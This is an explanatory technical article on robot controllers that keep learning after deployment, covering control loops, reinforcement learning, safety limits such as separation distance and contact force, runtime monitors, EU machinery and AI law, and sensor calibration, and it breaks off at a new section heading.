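# Robot controllers that keep learning: sensing, control instructions and safety testing in simulation

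## What a learning robot controller is and how its control loop works

A robot's controller is the program that turns sensor measurements into instructions for the motors. Engineers can write its rules by hand, or they can train a neural network to map measurements to instructions. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, until the robot does the task well. Roboticists call the result a learned controller, or policy. Training usually stops before the robot is put into use, but in online learning, software keeps adjusting the parameters using data gathered while the controller runs the physical robot.

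Few robots in use today learn like this. Most are industrial machines that repeat one job, such as spray-painting cars, according to Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, who put the number in use at around 5 million. The case for online learning is that the conditions of a job change over time. After deployment, a controller encounters new payloads, changed dynamics, degraded images and wear, according to *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, a survey of robot learning by Zhang and Deng (2026). A controller that stopped learning at the factory has to handle these changes with fixed parameters.

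For example, a robot arm might share a workbench with a person, picking up parts and putting them in place while its controller learns to do this faster. The arm's hand moves at up to 1.0 m/s and brakes at 5 m/s², so from full speed it stops in 0.2 s (1.0 ÷ 5) and travels 0.1 m while stopping (1.0² ÷ 10). The controller takes 0.1 s to turn a camera image into an instruction, and at full speed the hand moves another 0.1 m in that time. So if the person's fingers appear in an image, the hand can still travel 0.2 m before it stops, even if the next instruction is to brake.

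The controller sends 10 instructions a second, and the motors' own control loops run 1,000 times a second. All these numbers are illustrative, but the two rates match those of the Franka research arm in *USER* (Zang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a software system for training controllers directly on physical robots.

### One pass through the loop

The loop starts with measurement. Encoders measure the joint angles, a force sensor measures how hard the hand is pushing, and a camera supplies an image. Each time-stamped measurement that reaches the controller is a sensing signal. For a pick-and-place task much like the one at the bench, Zang and colleagues gave the controller two small images (128 by 128 pixels), one from a wrist camera and one from a camera looking down at 45 degrees, plus 20 numbers about the arm.

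Software then estimates the current state from those signals: where the part lies, how the arm is moving and whether the person is reaching in. The estimate can be wrong because the measurements are noisy and already slightly old. On some robots, a separate program makes this estimate. In many learned controllers, the network makes it internally while turning images into instructions, so engineers never see it written down.

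Next, the controller picks a control instruction. In the pick-and-place task, this instruction is seven numbers: three for a small change in the hand's position, three for a small change in its orientation, and one for the gripper.

The instruction does not drive the motors directly. It sets a target, and a much faster loop near the motors works out the torque, or turning force, that pulls each joint toward that target. *Tune to Learn* (2026), a study of how the settings of this fast loop affect learning, gives the calculation for a seven-joint arm:

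$$\tau = K_p(q_{\text{des}} - q) - K_d\,\dot{q} + \tau_{\text{ff}}$$

Here $q_{\text{des}}$ is the commanded joint position, $q$ is the measured position and $\dot{q}$ is the joint's speed. The first term acts like a spring with stiffness $K_p$, so the motor pulls harder the further the joint is from its target. The second term is damping, which resists fast motion and keeps the arm from oscillating around the target. The last term is any extra torque the software adds in advance. At the bench, this calculation runs 100 times for every instruction the controller sends. The arm moves, the sensors measure again, and the next pass begins.

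Zhang and Deng point out that a position loop of this kind cannot distinguish intended contact from an obstacle. If a person's forearm is between the robot's hand and its target, the error stays large, and the spring term increases the torque with the error until something yields or a limit trips. Only the slow loop or a separate check can recognize that the obstacle is a person.

*Wrench-ACT* (2026), which studies controllers that command forces directly, tested how slowly the slow loop can run when plugging in an industrial connector. When the controller computed new actions 50 times a second, it succeeded in 80% of rollouts (a rollout is one run of a controller from a starting state). At 30 times a second, with older predictions filling the gaps, success fell to 36%, and at once a second to 12%. Each slower setting got only 25 rollouts, so small differences between the lowest success rates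 mean little, but the first drop is too large to be due to chance. It probably reflects running a controller below its intended rate more than any universal minimum, since Zang and colleagues train a controller at 10 steps a second to plug in a charger, a task that needs sub-millimetre precision.

### How the controller learns

Four terms describe what the controller learns from. The *state* is the full situation at one moment, including anything the sensors miss, such as a screw that has rolled behind a box. The *observation* is the part of the state that reaches the controller. An *action* is the controller's output, here a control instruction. The *reward* is a numerical score for what happened.

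In reinforcement learning the controller tries actions, and an algorithm shifts its parameters toward the ones that led to more reward. The quantity to maximise is the expected value of

$$\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number a little below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The reward itself can be very plain. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, trained a second network to judge from camera images whether the task was complete. Completion earned a positive reward and everything else essentially zero.

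Discounting future rewards favours speed. With $\gamma = 0.96$ and 10 steps a second, the settings Zang and colleagues use, a reward of 1 for placing a part after 5 s is worth $0.96^{50}$, or about 0.13, at the start of the run. Halving the time to 2.5 s nearly triples that value, to about 0.36. No term in the sum depends on the person at the bench. Unless an engineer adds one or imposes a limit from outside, a placement that passes 2 cm from someone's wrist scores as well as one that stays half a metre away, and scores better if the closer path is shorter.

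Imitation learning does not use a reward. People demonstrate the task, often by steering the robot remotely, and training reduces the difference between the controller's actions and theirs. The method is weak in situations nobody demonstrated, because once the arm drifts off the demonstrated paths, the data contain no examples of how to return. Zhang and Deng describe how the errors then compound.

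Luo and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with imitation learning on tasks ranging from seating a memory card to fitting a timing belt. Reinforcement learning, with a person stepping in to correct the robot, reached 100% success, while imitation learning on the same amount of human data averaged 49.7%. The reinforcement-learned controllers were also faster, taking 5.4 s per cycle compared with 9.6 s. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training on the robot, and the timing belt took six. The gains varied by task. Imitation learning already succeeded 95% of the time at clipping a cable, and the two methods were almost equally fast at flipping an object in a pan. The methods also overlap, since the reinforcement learning began from 20 to 30 human demonstrations.

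### Three meanings of "learning" in a deployed robot

"The robot learns" can describe three quite different arrangements, and people mix them up constantly.

In the simplest case, the controller learns once and is then frozen. This can be true even of a controller that learned on physical robots. The controllers in *RL-100* (2025) did their reinforcement learning that way, and one then ran for seven hours in a shopping mall with its parameters unchanged.

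A frozen controller can also adapt through its inputs or its memory, and clearing the memory restores its original behaviour. *RMA* (2021), an early and influential walking controller for legged robots, takes in the robot's current state, its previous action and eight numbers that summarise conditions such as load and friction. A separate module estimates those eight numbers as the robot walks. When the ground changes, the estimate changes and so does the gait, but the controller's parameters stay the same. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys many newer versions of the idea, which use a demonstration, a correction or a stored record of earlier attempts instead of the eight numbers.

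In the remaining arrangement, online learning proper, the parameters themselves change during use. *Training in Deployment* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) had a two-armed robot work under a human supervisor who took over when it got into trouble. A learner updated the controller in the background and published a new version after every five successful episodes, all within a session of less than an hour. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 16 robots that shared one controller and pooled their experience. The learner sent out a new version every 50 training steps. After about 60 robot-hours, the average score over eight tasks was 0.95, up from 0.88 for the starting version. The paper states that its learning framework does not explicitly model execution safety.

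Some systems are borderline cases. *RoboTTT* (2026) keeps the main parameters frozen but has a small set of "fast weights" that change as the robot runs, compressing what it has seen so far. These weights function as a memory, but Huang and colleagues count any change to a neural component during deployment as a parameter change, even if the rest stays fixed. Their definition seems better for safety purposes. A tester would still want to know whether the fast weights return to their starting values between jobs.

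### Why changing parameters are hard to assure

Test results describe the version of the controller that was tested. For a frozen controller, whose parameters don't change, that is also the version in use. A frozen controller with a memory is harder to test, because the tests have to cover what the memory might come to hold. If the parameters change after testing, the results describe an earlier version of the controller.

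Gu and colleagues switch controller versions only between episodes, so each rollout belongs to exactly one version. They used 20 rollouts per task to evaluate a controller, but during learning they published a new version every five successful episodes, so a typical version would be replaced before it had run as many times as an evaluation required. Even 20 rollouts is a small sample, since a controller that fails once in 100 attempts gets through 20 without a failure about 82% of the time ($0.99^{20}$). Rachman and colleagues calculate that 99% reliability over a working day of 10,000 movements means 100 mistakes.

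Engineers mostly can't inspect an update to a neural network and see how it changed the controller's behaviour. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mathematical methods for checking controllers, lists poor interpretability and poor behaviour in unfamiliar situations as well-known weaknesses of learned controllers. An update that speeds up placing could also change what the arm does when a sleeve crosses the camera's view, and engineers couldn't see this from the new parameters. Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues (2026) warn in *SLowRL* that a controller may also get worse during refinement, temporarily or permanently. When they refined a fragile jumping controller for a four-legged robot without safeguards, they counted an average of 69 falls and crashes per training run.

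The other difficulty is that the robot has to try a faster path to find out whether it works, and the trial is informative because the result is uncertain. Some algorithms deliberately encourage unpredictable actions. Soft Actor-Critic, one of the methods that Zang and colleagues provide, maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness in the controller's choices. Luo and colleagues therefore require the low-level control beneath the learner to be safe even under random actions. The same reasoning supports using a safety filter at a shared bench. The filter checks instructions on their way from the controller to the motors and can alter or replace them.

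Gathering data with a frozen controller and training afterwards could avoid much of this and leave time for tests before the new version goes to work. Gu and colleagues compared the two approaches and found similar results. Updating during the session completed one or two more rollouts out of 20 on three tasks and tied on the fourth. Its main advantage was that improved versions arrived within the session. Whether that is worth having when the robot works next to a person depends on how quickly someone can check an update, and Zhang and Deng find that humans still have to verify that an update is a real gain.

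### The simulated copy

Much of the checking can happen in a simulated copy, where no one can get hurt. The copy is a computer model of the robot and its surroundings that responds to instructions as the real robot should. For the arm at the bench, it would include the masses of the links, the friction in the joints, the 0.1 s delay, the parts, and some model of the person.

Before the physical robot operates, the controller first runs in the simulated copy for as many rollouts as the computer allows, including some where a hand enters the workspace at the worst moment. Daneshmand and colleagues trained their controller in one simulator, then refined it in another that calculates contact forces differently and runs in real time, as the physical robot must. A controller that copes only with the quirks of the first simulator may fail in the second, before it reaches hardware. Using a second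 simulator does not remove the reality gap, which is the difference between the copy's predictions and the physical robot's behavior.

The other use is to run the copy beside the robot during operation. Zhang and Deng propose a learned predictor of this sort, which receives the current state and a copy of each command and forecasts the sensor readings. Each forecast can be checked a moment later, when the true measurement arrives. They present this as a hypothesis to test, and they say that no current model of this kind is fast enough to steer the robot from inside the loop. A slower one could still score a proposed movement before the arm begins it. A forecast would have to be ready within 0.1 s to influence the next instruction at the bench.

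## Setting the safety limits and meeting the law

Before testing a controller in simulation, engineers have to decide what counts as a failure. To do this, they set safety limits, which are conditions that a sensor can measure and that must hold at all times, such as a minimum distance or a maximum force. "The arm must not hurt anyone" can't serve as a safety limit, because neither a scanner nor a simulator can measure it.

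### From a hazard to a number

The method for setting safety limits is older than learning robots, and machine builders know it from ISO 12100, the general standard on risk assessment. (A revision, CEN's *Safety of machinery* (2025), is due for publication in April 2027.) The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), better known as the Machinery Regulation, also requires it. The manufacturer writes down what the machine is for and how people will predictably misuse it, lists the hazards, and estimates how bad each injury could be and how probable it is. Then the manufacturer reduces the risks that are too high and repeats the process. The remedies come in a fixed order. The manufacturer first designs the hazard out, for example by rounding off the gripper's edges, then adds protective devices, such as a scanner, and only then warns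 users about what remains.

A protective device can itself fail, so engineers also choose how reliable it has to be. ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related control systems, has them answer three questions about each hazard. Is the injury slight or serious? Is the person exposed rarely or often? Can the person usually get out of the way? The answers lead to one of five performance levels, from a (the least reliable) to e. For the bench, the result might look like this:

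| Hazard | Injury | Exposure | Can the person avoid it? | Level | Safety limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The moving hand hits the person | Serious | Often | Under some conditions | d | At least 0.80 m away at full speed |
| The hand pins fingers to the bench | Serious | Often | Under some conditions | d | At most 140 N of lasting force |
| The arm lifts a part too early and drops it | Slight | Often | Under some conditions | b | No movement until the gripper is closed |

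The middle columns are judgements, and a different judgement can change the level. For example, an assessor who thinks the person has almost no chance of dodging the hand would have to require level e for it.

Level d means the average probability of a dangerous failure is at least 10⁻⁷ but below 10⁻⁶ per hour. This range applies to the whole chain, from the sensor through the logic to whatever stops the motors. Near the upper limit, an arm that works 2,000 hours a year would lose its protection about once in 500 years, but a company with 1,000 such arms should expect about two failures a year. A dangerous failure means the protection would not work if needed, so it causes an injury only if someone is also in the way.

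To show that a system has reached a given safety level, designers use failure data for its components, duplicate channels, self-tests that catch faults, and a disciplined process for writing the software. These methods don't suit a neural network well, because its mistakes come from its training rather than from worn parts, and no catalogue lists their rate. Measuring a rate as low as one in a million hours would take an impractical number of tests. This is the main engineering reason for using a simpler system than the learned controller to protect people.

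ISO 10218, updated in 2025, sets the detailed requirements for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot and Part 2 the finished installation. The 2011 edition generally required level d and a structure that tolerates any single fault, whereas the 2025 edition sets requirements for individual safety functions. It also drops the term "collaborative robot" and calls only applications collaborative, because an arm that is harmless with a soft gripper may be lethal with a blade.

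### How hard may the robot touch someone?

One way to let people work beside a moving arm is to accept contact and limit its force. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification whose content is now part of the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, sets a maximum force and pressure for each part of the body. The force limit is 140 N for a trapped hand and doubles to 280 N for a brief blow from which the hand can recoil. The limit for a trapped face is 65 N, and it does not double for a brief blow.

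The pressure limit rules out sharp edges that the force limit alone would allow. If a gripper presses on the back of a trapped hand with 140 N through a corner of 1 cm², the pressure is 140 N/cm², which is below the limit of about 190 N/cm². Through half that area, the same force produces 280 N/cm², so the gripper exceeds the pressure limit even though the force is within its own limit.

For a blow, the specification treats the body part as a mass behind a spring. The peak force is

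$$F = v\sqrt{\mu k}, \qquad \mu = \frac{m_h m_r}{m_h + m_r}$$

where $v$ is the speed of contact, $k$ the stiffness of the body part, $m_h$ its mass and $m_r$ the effective mass of the robot. A hand counts as 0.6 kg with a stiffness of 75,000 N/m. If the bench arm has an effective mass of 9 kg (another illustrative number), a blow at 1.0 m/s peaks at about 205 N, which a free hand is allowed to take.

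A hand lying flat on the bench can't recoil, so in a rough extension of the same model, $\mu$ becomes the full 9 kg and the peak force rises to about 820 N. The arm would have to slow to about 0.34 m/s to stay under 280 N, and even then it mustn't keep pressing with more than 140 N. Contact limits alone therefore can't protect the person at this bench when the arm moves at full speed, so it has to stay a safe distance away.

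### How far away must the person be?

Speed and separation monitoring means that the robot always has room to stop before anyone can reach it. The required distance is the sum of everything that could close the gap:

$$S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + \frac{v_r^2}{2a} + C$$

Here $v_h$ is the person's speed, $v_r$ the robot's speed, $T_r$ the reaction time, $T_s$ the stopping time and $a$ the braking deceleration. $C$ is an allowance for reach and measurement error.

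The bench has a separate safety-rated scanner that reacts in 0.1 s and triggers the stop without going through the learned controller. The person walks towards the arm at 1.6 m/s, the usual design speed.

- During the 0.1 s of reaction and 0.2 s of braking, the person covers 1.6 × 0.3 = 0.48 m.
- The arm moves 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m before the brakes act.
- It moves another 0.10 m while braking.
- Reach and measurement error add 0.12 m.

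The total is 0.80 m, and more than half of it is the distance the person walks. Better brakes would reduce the total mostly by giving the person less time to walk before the robot stops.

The 0.12 m is the least robust of these numbers because it applies only if the scanner looks across the bench at the height where hands come in. A scanner near the floor detects legs, and a person's hand can be far ahead of their legs. For that arrangement, the 2010 edition of ISO 13855, the standard for positioning such devices, adds at least 0.85 m for reach. The separation would then be more than 1.5 m, and a person and the robot could hardly share the bench.

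At lower speeds the arm can work closer to the person. With the bench's numbers, the formula simplifies to

$$S = 0.28 + 0.42\,v_r + 0.1\,v_r^2$$

in metres, with $v_r$ in m/s. At 0.5 m/s the distance is about 0.52 m and at 0.25 m/s about 0.39 m, so an installation can slow the arm in stages as someone approaches. The formula also shows what learning must leave alone. A controller that found it could place parts faster by moving at 1.2 m/s would need 0.93 m, and a scanner set to 0.80 m would stop the arm too late. The speed cap therefore has to sit outside the learned controller, along with the distance. The same goes for anything that weakens braking, such as a heavier part in the gripper.

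### Rules about order

Some hazards depend on the order of events, which a threshold can't express. At the bench, the arm must not lift until the gripper has closed on the part. Temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences, makes that precise. Let $g$ mean that the controller has commanded a grasp, $m$ that the next instruction would move the arm, and $c$ that the gripper's sensor reads closed. The rule is

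$$\mathbf{G}\,\bigl(g \rightarrow (\neg m \;\mathbf{W}\; c)\bigr)$$

$\mathbf{G}$ means "at every step", the arrow means "if … then", $\neg$ means "not", and $\mathbf{W}$ means "until", though the awaited event may never happen. Together, they mean that whenever the controller commands a grasp, no instruction may move the arm until the gripper is closed.

A monitor is a small program that checks such a rule while the robot runs. It doesn't need to store the whole history, because the "until" part unfolds one step at a time:

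$$\neg m \,\mathbf{W}\, c \;\equiv\; c \,\lor\, \bigl(\neg m \land \mathbf{X}(\neg m \,\mathbf{W}\, c)\bigr)$$

$\mathbf{X}$ means "at the next step". So either the gripper is closed now and the wait is over, or the arm must stay still now and the same rule applies again a step later. All the monitor has to remember is whether it is still waiting. With 10 instructions a second, one grasp could go like this:

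| Time since grasp command | Would the instruction move the arm? | Gripper closed? | Monitor's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | No | No | Keep waiting |
| 0.1 s | No | No | Keep waiting |
| 0.2 s | Yes | No | Rule broken if sent: hold the arm still |
| 0.3 s | Yes | Yes | Rule met: let the arm lift |

The monitor detects the mistake at 0.2 s, before any movement, because it reads the instruction before the motors receive it. A monitor that watched only the joint angles would detect the lift only after it had begun.

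A stronger version of "until" also requires the gripper to close eventually. A finite recording can show that the arm moved too early, but it can't prove that the gripper will never close, since it might close just after the recording ends. Engineers who want this guarantee usually add a deadline, such as one second. The rule stops applying once the gripper closes, so it allows the gripper to open again halfway across the bench, and a second rule has to cover carrying. A gripper that closes without gripping anything may also read "closed".

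The distance limit can be written in the same notation as $\mathbf{G}(d \geq 0.80)$ while the arm runs at full speed. A variant called signal temporal logic also returns a margin. If the closest approach in a rollout was 0.85 m, the margin is 0.05 m. A tester can then search for rollouts with a smaller margin.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation also requires manufacturers to fit devices that ensure the right order where safety depends on starting or stopping in a particular sequence.

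### What European law requires of a machine that learns

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. It binds anyone who makes machinery for sale in the EU and any company that builds a robot for its own use. It exempts machines specially designed for research and temporary use in laboratories, and this exemption would cover many experimental learning robots.

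Manufacturers of most machines assess their own products, declare that they conform and attach the CE mark. Annex I of Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 lists the exceptions. For everything in Part A of that list, a notified body (an independent assessor that a member state has designated) must take part in the assessment, as the draft minutes of the Commission's Machinery Expert Group (2026) confirm. Part A includes safety components that rely on machine learning to perform a safety function and whose behaviour is "fully or partially self-evolving". It also includes machinery with such systems built in, though the stricter assessment then covers only the learned system. According to the regulation's preamble, lawmakers included these systems because they depend on data, are opaque, act autonomously and connect to networks, which could make harm more probable and more severe.

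Annex III sets out the safety requirements, several of which deal with learning. The risk assessment must include hazards that the manufacturer can foresee, at the time of sale, from the machine's intended evolution. For the bench arm, that means assessing the controllers that learning might produce as well as the one it ships with. Nobody can list all of those controllers, so a workable assessment probably has to be based on what stays fixed, such as the speed cap and the scanner.

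Under section 1.2.1 of the annex, the manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions during the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may alter settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazard, and this expressly includes the learning phase. Parameters must not change in an uncontrolled way where that could be dangerous. A self-evolving machine must also keep to its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. The section does not forbid online learning itself, so the bench arm's network may keep changing, provided that no change can alter the 0.80 m or 1.0 m/s limits or take the hand outside its workspace.

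The same section requires the machine to be able to keep a log of interventions and of every version of safety software uploaded after sale, for five years after each upload. Where software performs a safety function in a self-evolving machine, the manufacturer must also make it possible to record data on the software's safety-related decisions and to keep that data for one year. Authorities can ask for either record, but only to check that the machine conforms.

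The five-year log wouldn't have to include updates from a learner outside the safety function, however often it updates the controller, because those updates aren't safety software. But section 1.1.9 requires machines to collect evidence of any modification to their installed software or its configuration, which seems broad enough to cover new network parameters.

A change that the manufacturer did not plan counts as a substantial modification if it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and dealing with that requires new guards or similar protective measures. Whoever made the change must then reassess the machine. Learning that the manufacturer planned and assessed from the start is not a substantial modification, but each update still needs testing.

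### Machinery leaves the direct reach of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets obligations for "high-risk" AI systems, and until July 2026 it was also due to cover learned safety components in machines. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, then moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A of the AI Act's first annex to Section B. The AI Act still determines which AI systems in Section B products are high-risk, but most of its requirements no longer apply to them directly.

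The European Commission must reintroduce those requirements by adding them to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are rules it can issue without a full new law. The acts must reflect the AI Act's provisions on risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, quality management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The amending regulation has been in force since 27 July 2026, and the delegated acts must apply by 2 August 2028. Until AI standards exist under the Machinery Regulation, a manufacturer can follow those written for the AI Act and be presumed to conform.

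Trade unions object to the change. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, written for the European Trade Union Confederation, Ståhl and Romani (2026) argue that it leaves safeguards unsettled for two years and that standards can't create a protection the law doesn't guarantee. They imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to detect a pedestrian and leaves no record of why.

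They are right that nobody yet knows how fully the safeguards will carry over. It is less clear that the move out of Section A caused the two-year gap. The same amending regulation postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, so the gap would have ended on the same day for a machine that had stayed in Section A. The forklift example also leaves out the Machinery Regulation's recording duty, which starts in January 2027 for self-evolving safety systems. But the Machinery Regulation has nothing comparable for now on training data, bias or AI quality management.

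### Does a frozen network "evolve"?

The Machinery Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". A controller that keeps learning at the bench is self-evolving under any interpretation, but people disagree about whether the term also covers networks that learned in the factory and no longer change. This matters because most learned safety components on sale will be of that kind.

On the narrow reading, "self-evolving" has its ordinary meaning, so it doesn't cover a frozen network. The wording of Annex I supports this reading because it refers to self-evolving behaviour "using machine learning approaches", and "self-evolving" would add almost nothing if it applied to every trained network. *Control systems in the new regulation*, from the French engineering reference Techniques de l'Ingénieur, also treats machine learning and self-evolving behaviour as separate properties.

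The broad reading has some official-sounding support. At a webinar of the European standards body CEN, a participant put the narrow reading to the speakers. The reply in CEN's *Gap-analysis of harmonised standards for machinery against the new Machinery Regulation* (2024) was that predictability matters more than the name, and that if nobody can predict how a system will react, "we should consider this self-evolving". Another answer was that any level of self-evolving behaviour is in scope. Intertek (2025) goes further and counts even networks "frozen" after training, because their behaviour emerged from learning. Intertek is a testing company that sells such assessments, so it stands to gain from a wide definition.

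The preamble can support either exempting a frozen network or covering it. It exempts software "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A frozen network can no longer learn, but nobody programmed it in the ordinary sense. The dangers that lawmakers named, such as opacity and dependence on data, also remain after training stops.

The narrow reading seems to fit the law's wording better, and the broad one its purpose. But predictability is a poor test, because a frozen network can always give the same output for the same image and still surprise its makers when given an image they never tried. One webinar participant complained that if "predictable" was the intended meaning, the law should use that word and define it.

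Official guidance hasn't settled the matter. The Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) records a "wide variety of positions" on AI safety functions among the experts drafting the Commission's guide. By 11 November 2026 the Commission had released four chapters of the guide, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, but the editorial group had still not fully approved the chapter on AI. Even when finished, the guide won't be binding. National market surveillance authorities decide, and after them the EU Court of Justice, as the CEN answers point out. A manufacturer with a frozen network in a safety function would be wise to plan for assessment by a notified body.

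### Keeping the learned controller out of the safety function

For the bench arm, the dispute may not matter. Part A of the list covers learned systems only if they ensure safety functions. This controller places parts, while the scanner and its fixed logic protect the person. Devices that detect people are in Part B, where the manufacturer can self-declare if harmonised standards (those the Commission has officially cited) cover all the relevant requirements and the manufacturer applies them in full. Otherwise, a notified body has to assess the scanner, whether or not the controller learns. Keeping the controller out of the safety function therefore changes the approval needed, because the controller itself doesn't require a notified body.

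The requirements to stay within a defined task and movement space and to remain correctable still apply to the control system of any self-evolving machine, even if the learned part has no safety function.

The AI Act's classification, which determines who will face the new requirements in 2028, is trickier. The Act counts any component whose failure endangers people as a safety component, even if its purpose has nothing to do with safety. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of an AI system that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. If the system's failure could produce carbon monoxide, it is a safety component. The July amendment narrowed the meaning of "safety function" but kept the criterion based on failure.

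A controller that swings a metal hand past someone at 1.0 m/s looks a lot like the gas example. The manufacturer's best answer is that the scanner stops the arm whatever the controller does, so a failure of the controller alone endangers nobody. An AI system is high-risk only if the product must also undergo third-party assessment, and an arm without a learned safety function isn't on the Part A list. On that reading, the bench controller is not high-risk, but the guidelines are a draft written before the move to Section B.

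All of this depends on the safety functions actually being separate from the learning controller. Under the Machinery Regulation, a safety function is one that carries out a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. If the manufacturer lets the network recognise hands in the camera image and therefore reduces the scanner's distance from 0.80 m to 0.50 m, the network is performing a safety function, whatever the manual calls it, and belongs in Part A. The same would apply if the risk assessment relied on the controller having learned to move gently enough to keep the force of a pinch below 140 N.

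### Robots that fall over, and the United States

The bench arm is safe once it stops, but a robot that balances on two legs may fall when an emergency stop cuts its power. A robot 1.7 m tall can land on someone standing well outside the 0.80 m distance.

ISO is writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright, whether on legs or wheels. In June 2026 it was at stage 30.20, meaning committee members were consulting on a draft. A wider enquiry and a final vote were still to come before publication. The draft applies only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it would not cover a humanoid in a shop or a home. It also leaves out robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls. A planned second part will cover installing the robots for particular jobs.

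The United States has no equivalent of the CE mark for industrial robots, and no federal agency approves them before sale. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the workplace regulator, has no standard specifically for robots. It relies on its general rules for guarding machines and locking off their power during maintenance, and on employers' duty to keep the workplace free of recognised serious hazards. The industry standard, ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, adopts ISO 10218:2025 and is voluntary, although OSHA can use such standards as evidence that an industry recognised a hazard. An American employer would therefore calculate much the same 0.80 m for the bench, but would not need federal approval, whether or not the controller was still learning.

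## Turning sensor signals into controller inputs

The 0.80 m limit at the bench protects the person only if a sensor measures the distance correctly and soon enough. The learned controller also depends on correct and timely measurements from its own sensors.

### What each sensor measures

A robot's sensors deliver readings at very different rates. On the Unitree G1, a humanoid 1.3 m tall, the joint and inertial sensors deliver about 200 readings a second, the camera 15 and the lidar (a laser range scanner) about 7 (Li, *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion*, 2026). *Chronos Policy* (2026), which tests controllers on real robots with disturbed timing, starts from 20 images and 90 force readings a second. The values below are rough because products differ widely. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes most of the failures.

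| Sensor | What it measures | Readings per second | Typical error | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint encoder | Joint angle and speed | 200–1,000 | Under 0.01 rad | Wrong zero position |
| Motor current or joint torque | Effort at each joint | 200–1,000 | Several newtons at the hand | Friction looks like contact |
| Inertial sensor | Acceleration and rate of turn | 200 or more | Small, but adds up over time | Offset shifts with heat and vibration |
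| Wrist force sensor | Total force and torque on the hand | 90–1,000 | About 1 N | Zero drifts; can't locate the contact |
| Touch sensor | Local pressure, shear or slip | 30–1,000 | Depends on the design | Wears out; measures little before contact |
| Camera | Colour and brightness | 15–30 | About a pixel | Glare, darkness, blur, blocked view |
| Depth camera | Distance at each pixel | 15–30 | 1–2 cm at 1 m | Plain, shiny or transparent surfaces |
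| Lidar | Distance along each laser beam | 7–20 | 2–3 cm | Dark surfaces, stray reflections, fog |

The farther the hand is from a joint, the more a small error in that joint's angle displaces it. *Contact-UAN* (2026), which trains humanoid controllers in simulation, adds random errors of up to 0.01 rad to the joint angles. An error of 0.01 rad at the base of the bench arm would misplace a hand 0.8 m away by 8 mm.

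Position errors from inertial sensors grow with time because software integrates acceleration twice to calculate position. If the estimate of the sensor's tilt is wrong by 1°, gravity appears as a false acceleration of 0.17 m/s², and the calculated position is off by 9 cm after one second and 8.6 m after ten. For force sensors, software subtracts a stored zero-load reading from every measurement. If someone resets the zero while the gripper holds a 0.5 kg part, every later reading is wrong by about 5 N.

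Many depth cameras compare two views, as human eyes do. A point appears in slightly different places in the two images, and the shift $d$ in pixels gives the distance:

$$Z = \frac{fB}{d}, \qquad \delta Z \approx \frac{Z^2}{fB}\,\delta d$$

Here $f$ is the focal length in pixels, $B$ is the distance between the lenses and $\delta$ marks an error. With $f = 600$ and $B = 5$ cm, half a pixel of error changes the measured distance to a surface by 17 mm at 1 m and by 67 mm at 2 m. Lidar times a light pulse instead, so its error grows much less with distance. However, at 7 scans a second, the bench arm's hand can move 14 cm between scans.

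### One clock and one set of coordinates

To combine measurements from two sensors, software has to know when each one was taken. *Physical AI* describes a sensor's clock with a rate $\alpha$ and an offset $\beta$, so that $t_{\text{sensor}} = \alpha\, t_{\text{ref}} + \beta$. If the camera's clock runs fast by 20 parts per million, it gains 72 ms in an hour. Without correction, software would then pair each image with joint angles from the wrong moment, and at full speed the hand moves 7 cm in 72 ms.

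The timestamp also needs a definition, because it can mark the start, middle or end of the exposure, or the moment the image reached the computer. Arrival time is the easiest to record but the most misleading, because it makes a delayed image appear more recent than it is. Software can align readings by interpolating between them, but it can't correct wrong timestamps. For fast motion, it is better to use a shared electrical trigger so that the sensors measure at the same time.

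Calibration relates each sensor's readings to physical units and to the robot's coordinates. If the software has the camera's angle wrong by 2°, it misplaces a part 0.8 m away by 28 mm. A timing error on a moving camera can produce the same displacement. Repeating the movement at half speed should distinguish the two, since only a displacement caused by timing would halve.

Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-RIG*, measured the effect of bad calibration on vision-language-action models, which are large networks that turn images and a written instruction into movements. In simulation, they rotated every commanded movement by 2 to 25 degrees, as a miscalibrated camera-to-arm alignment would. The average success rate of π0.5, a widely used model, fell from 0.969 to 0.751, while that of another model, X-VLA, barely changed (0.976 to 0.968). X-VLA outputs a target position, whereas π0.5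 outputs small changes in position. The researchers suggest that a fixed target allows repeated correction, while errors in small steps accumulate. The bench controller also commands small changes, so it may share the weakness. Training on more varied camera images didn't help, presumably because this fault leaves the images unchanged.

### Estimating the hand's position

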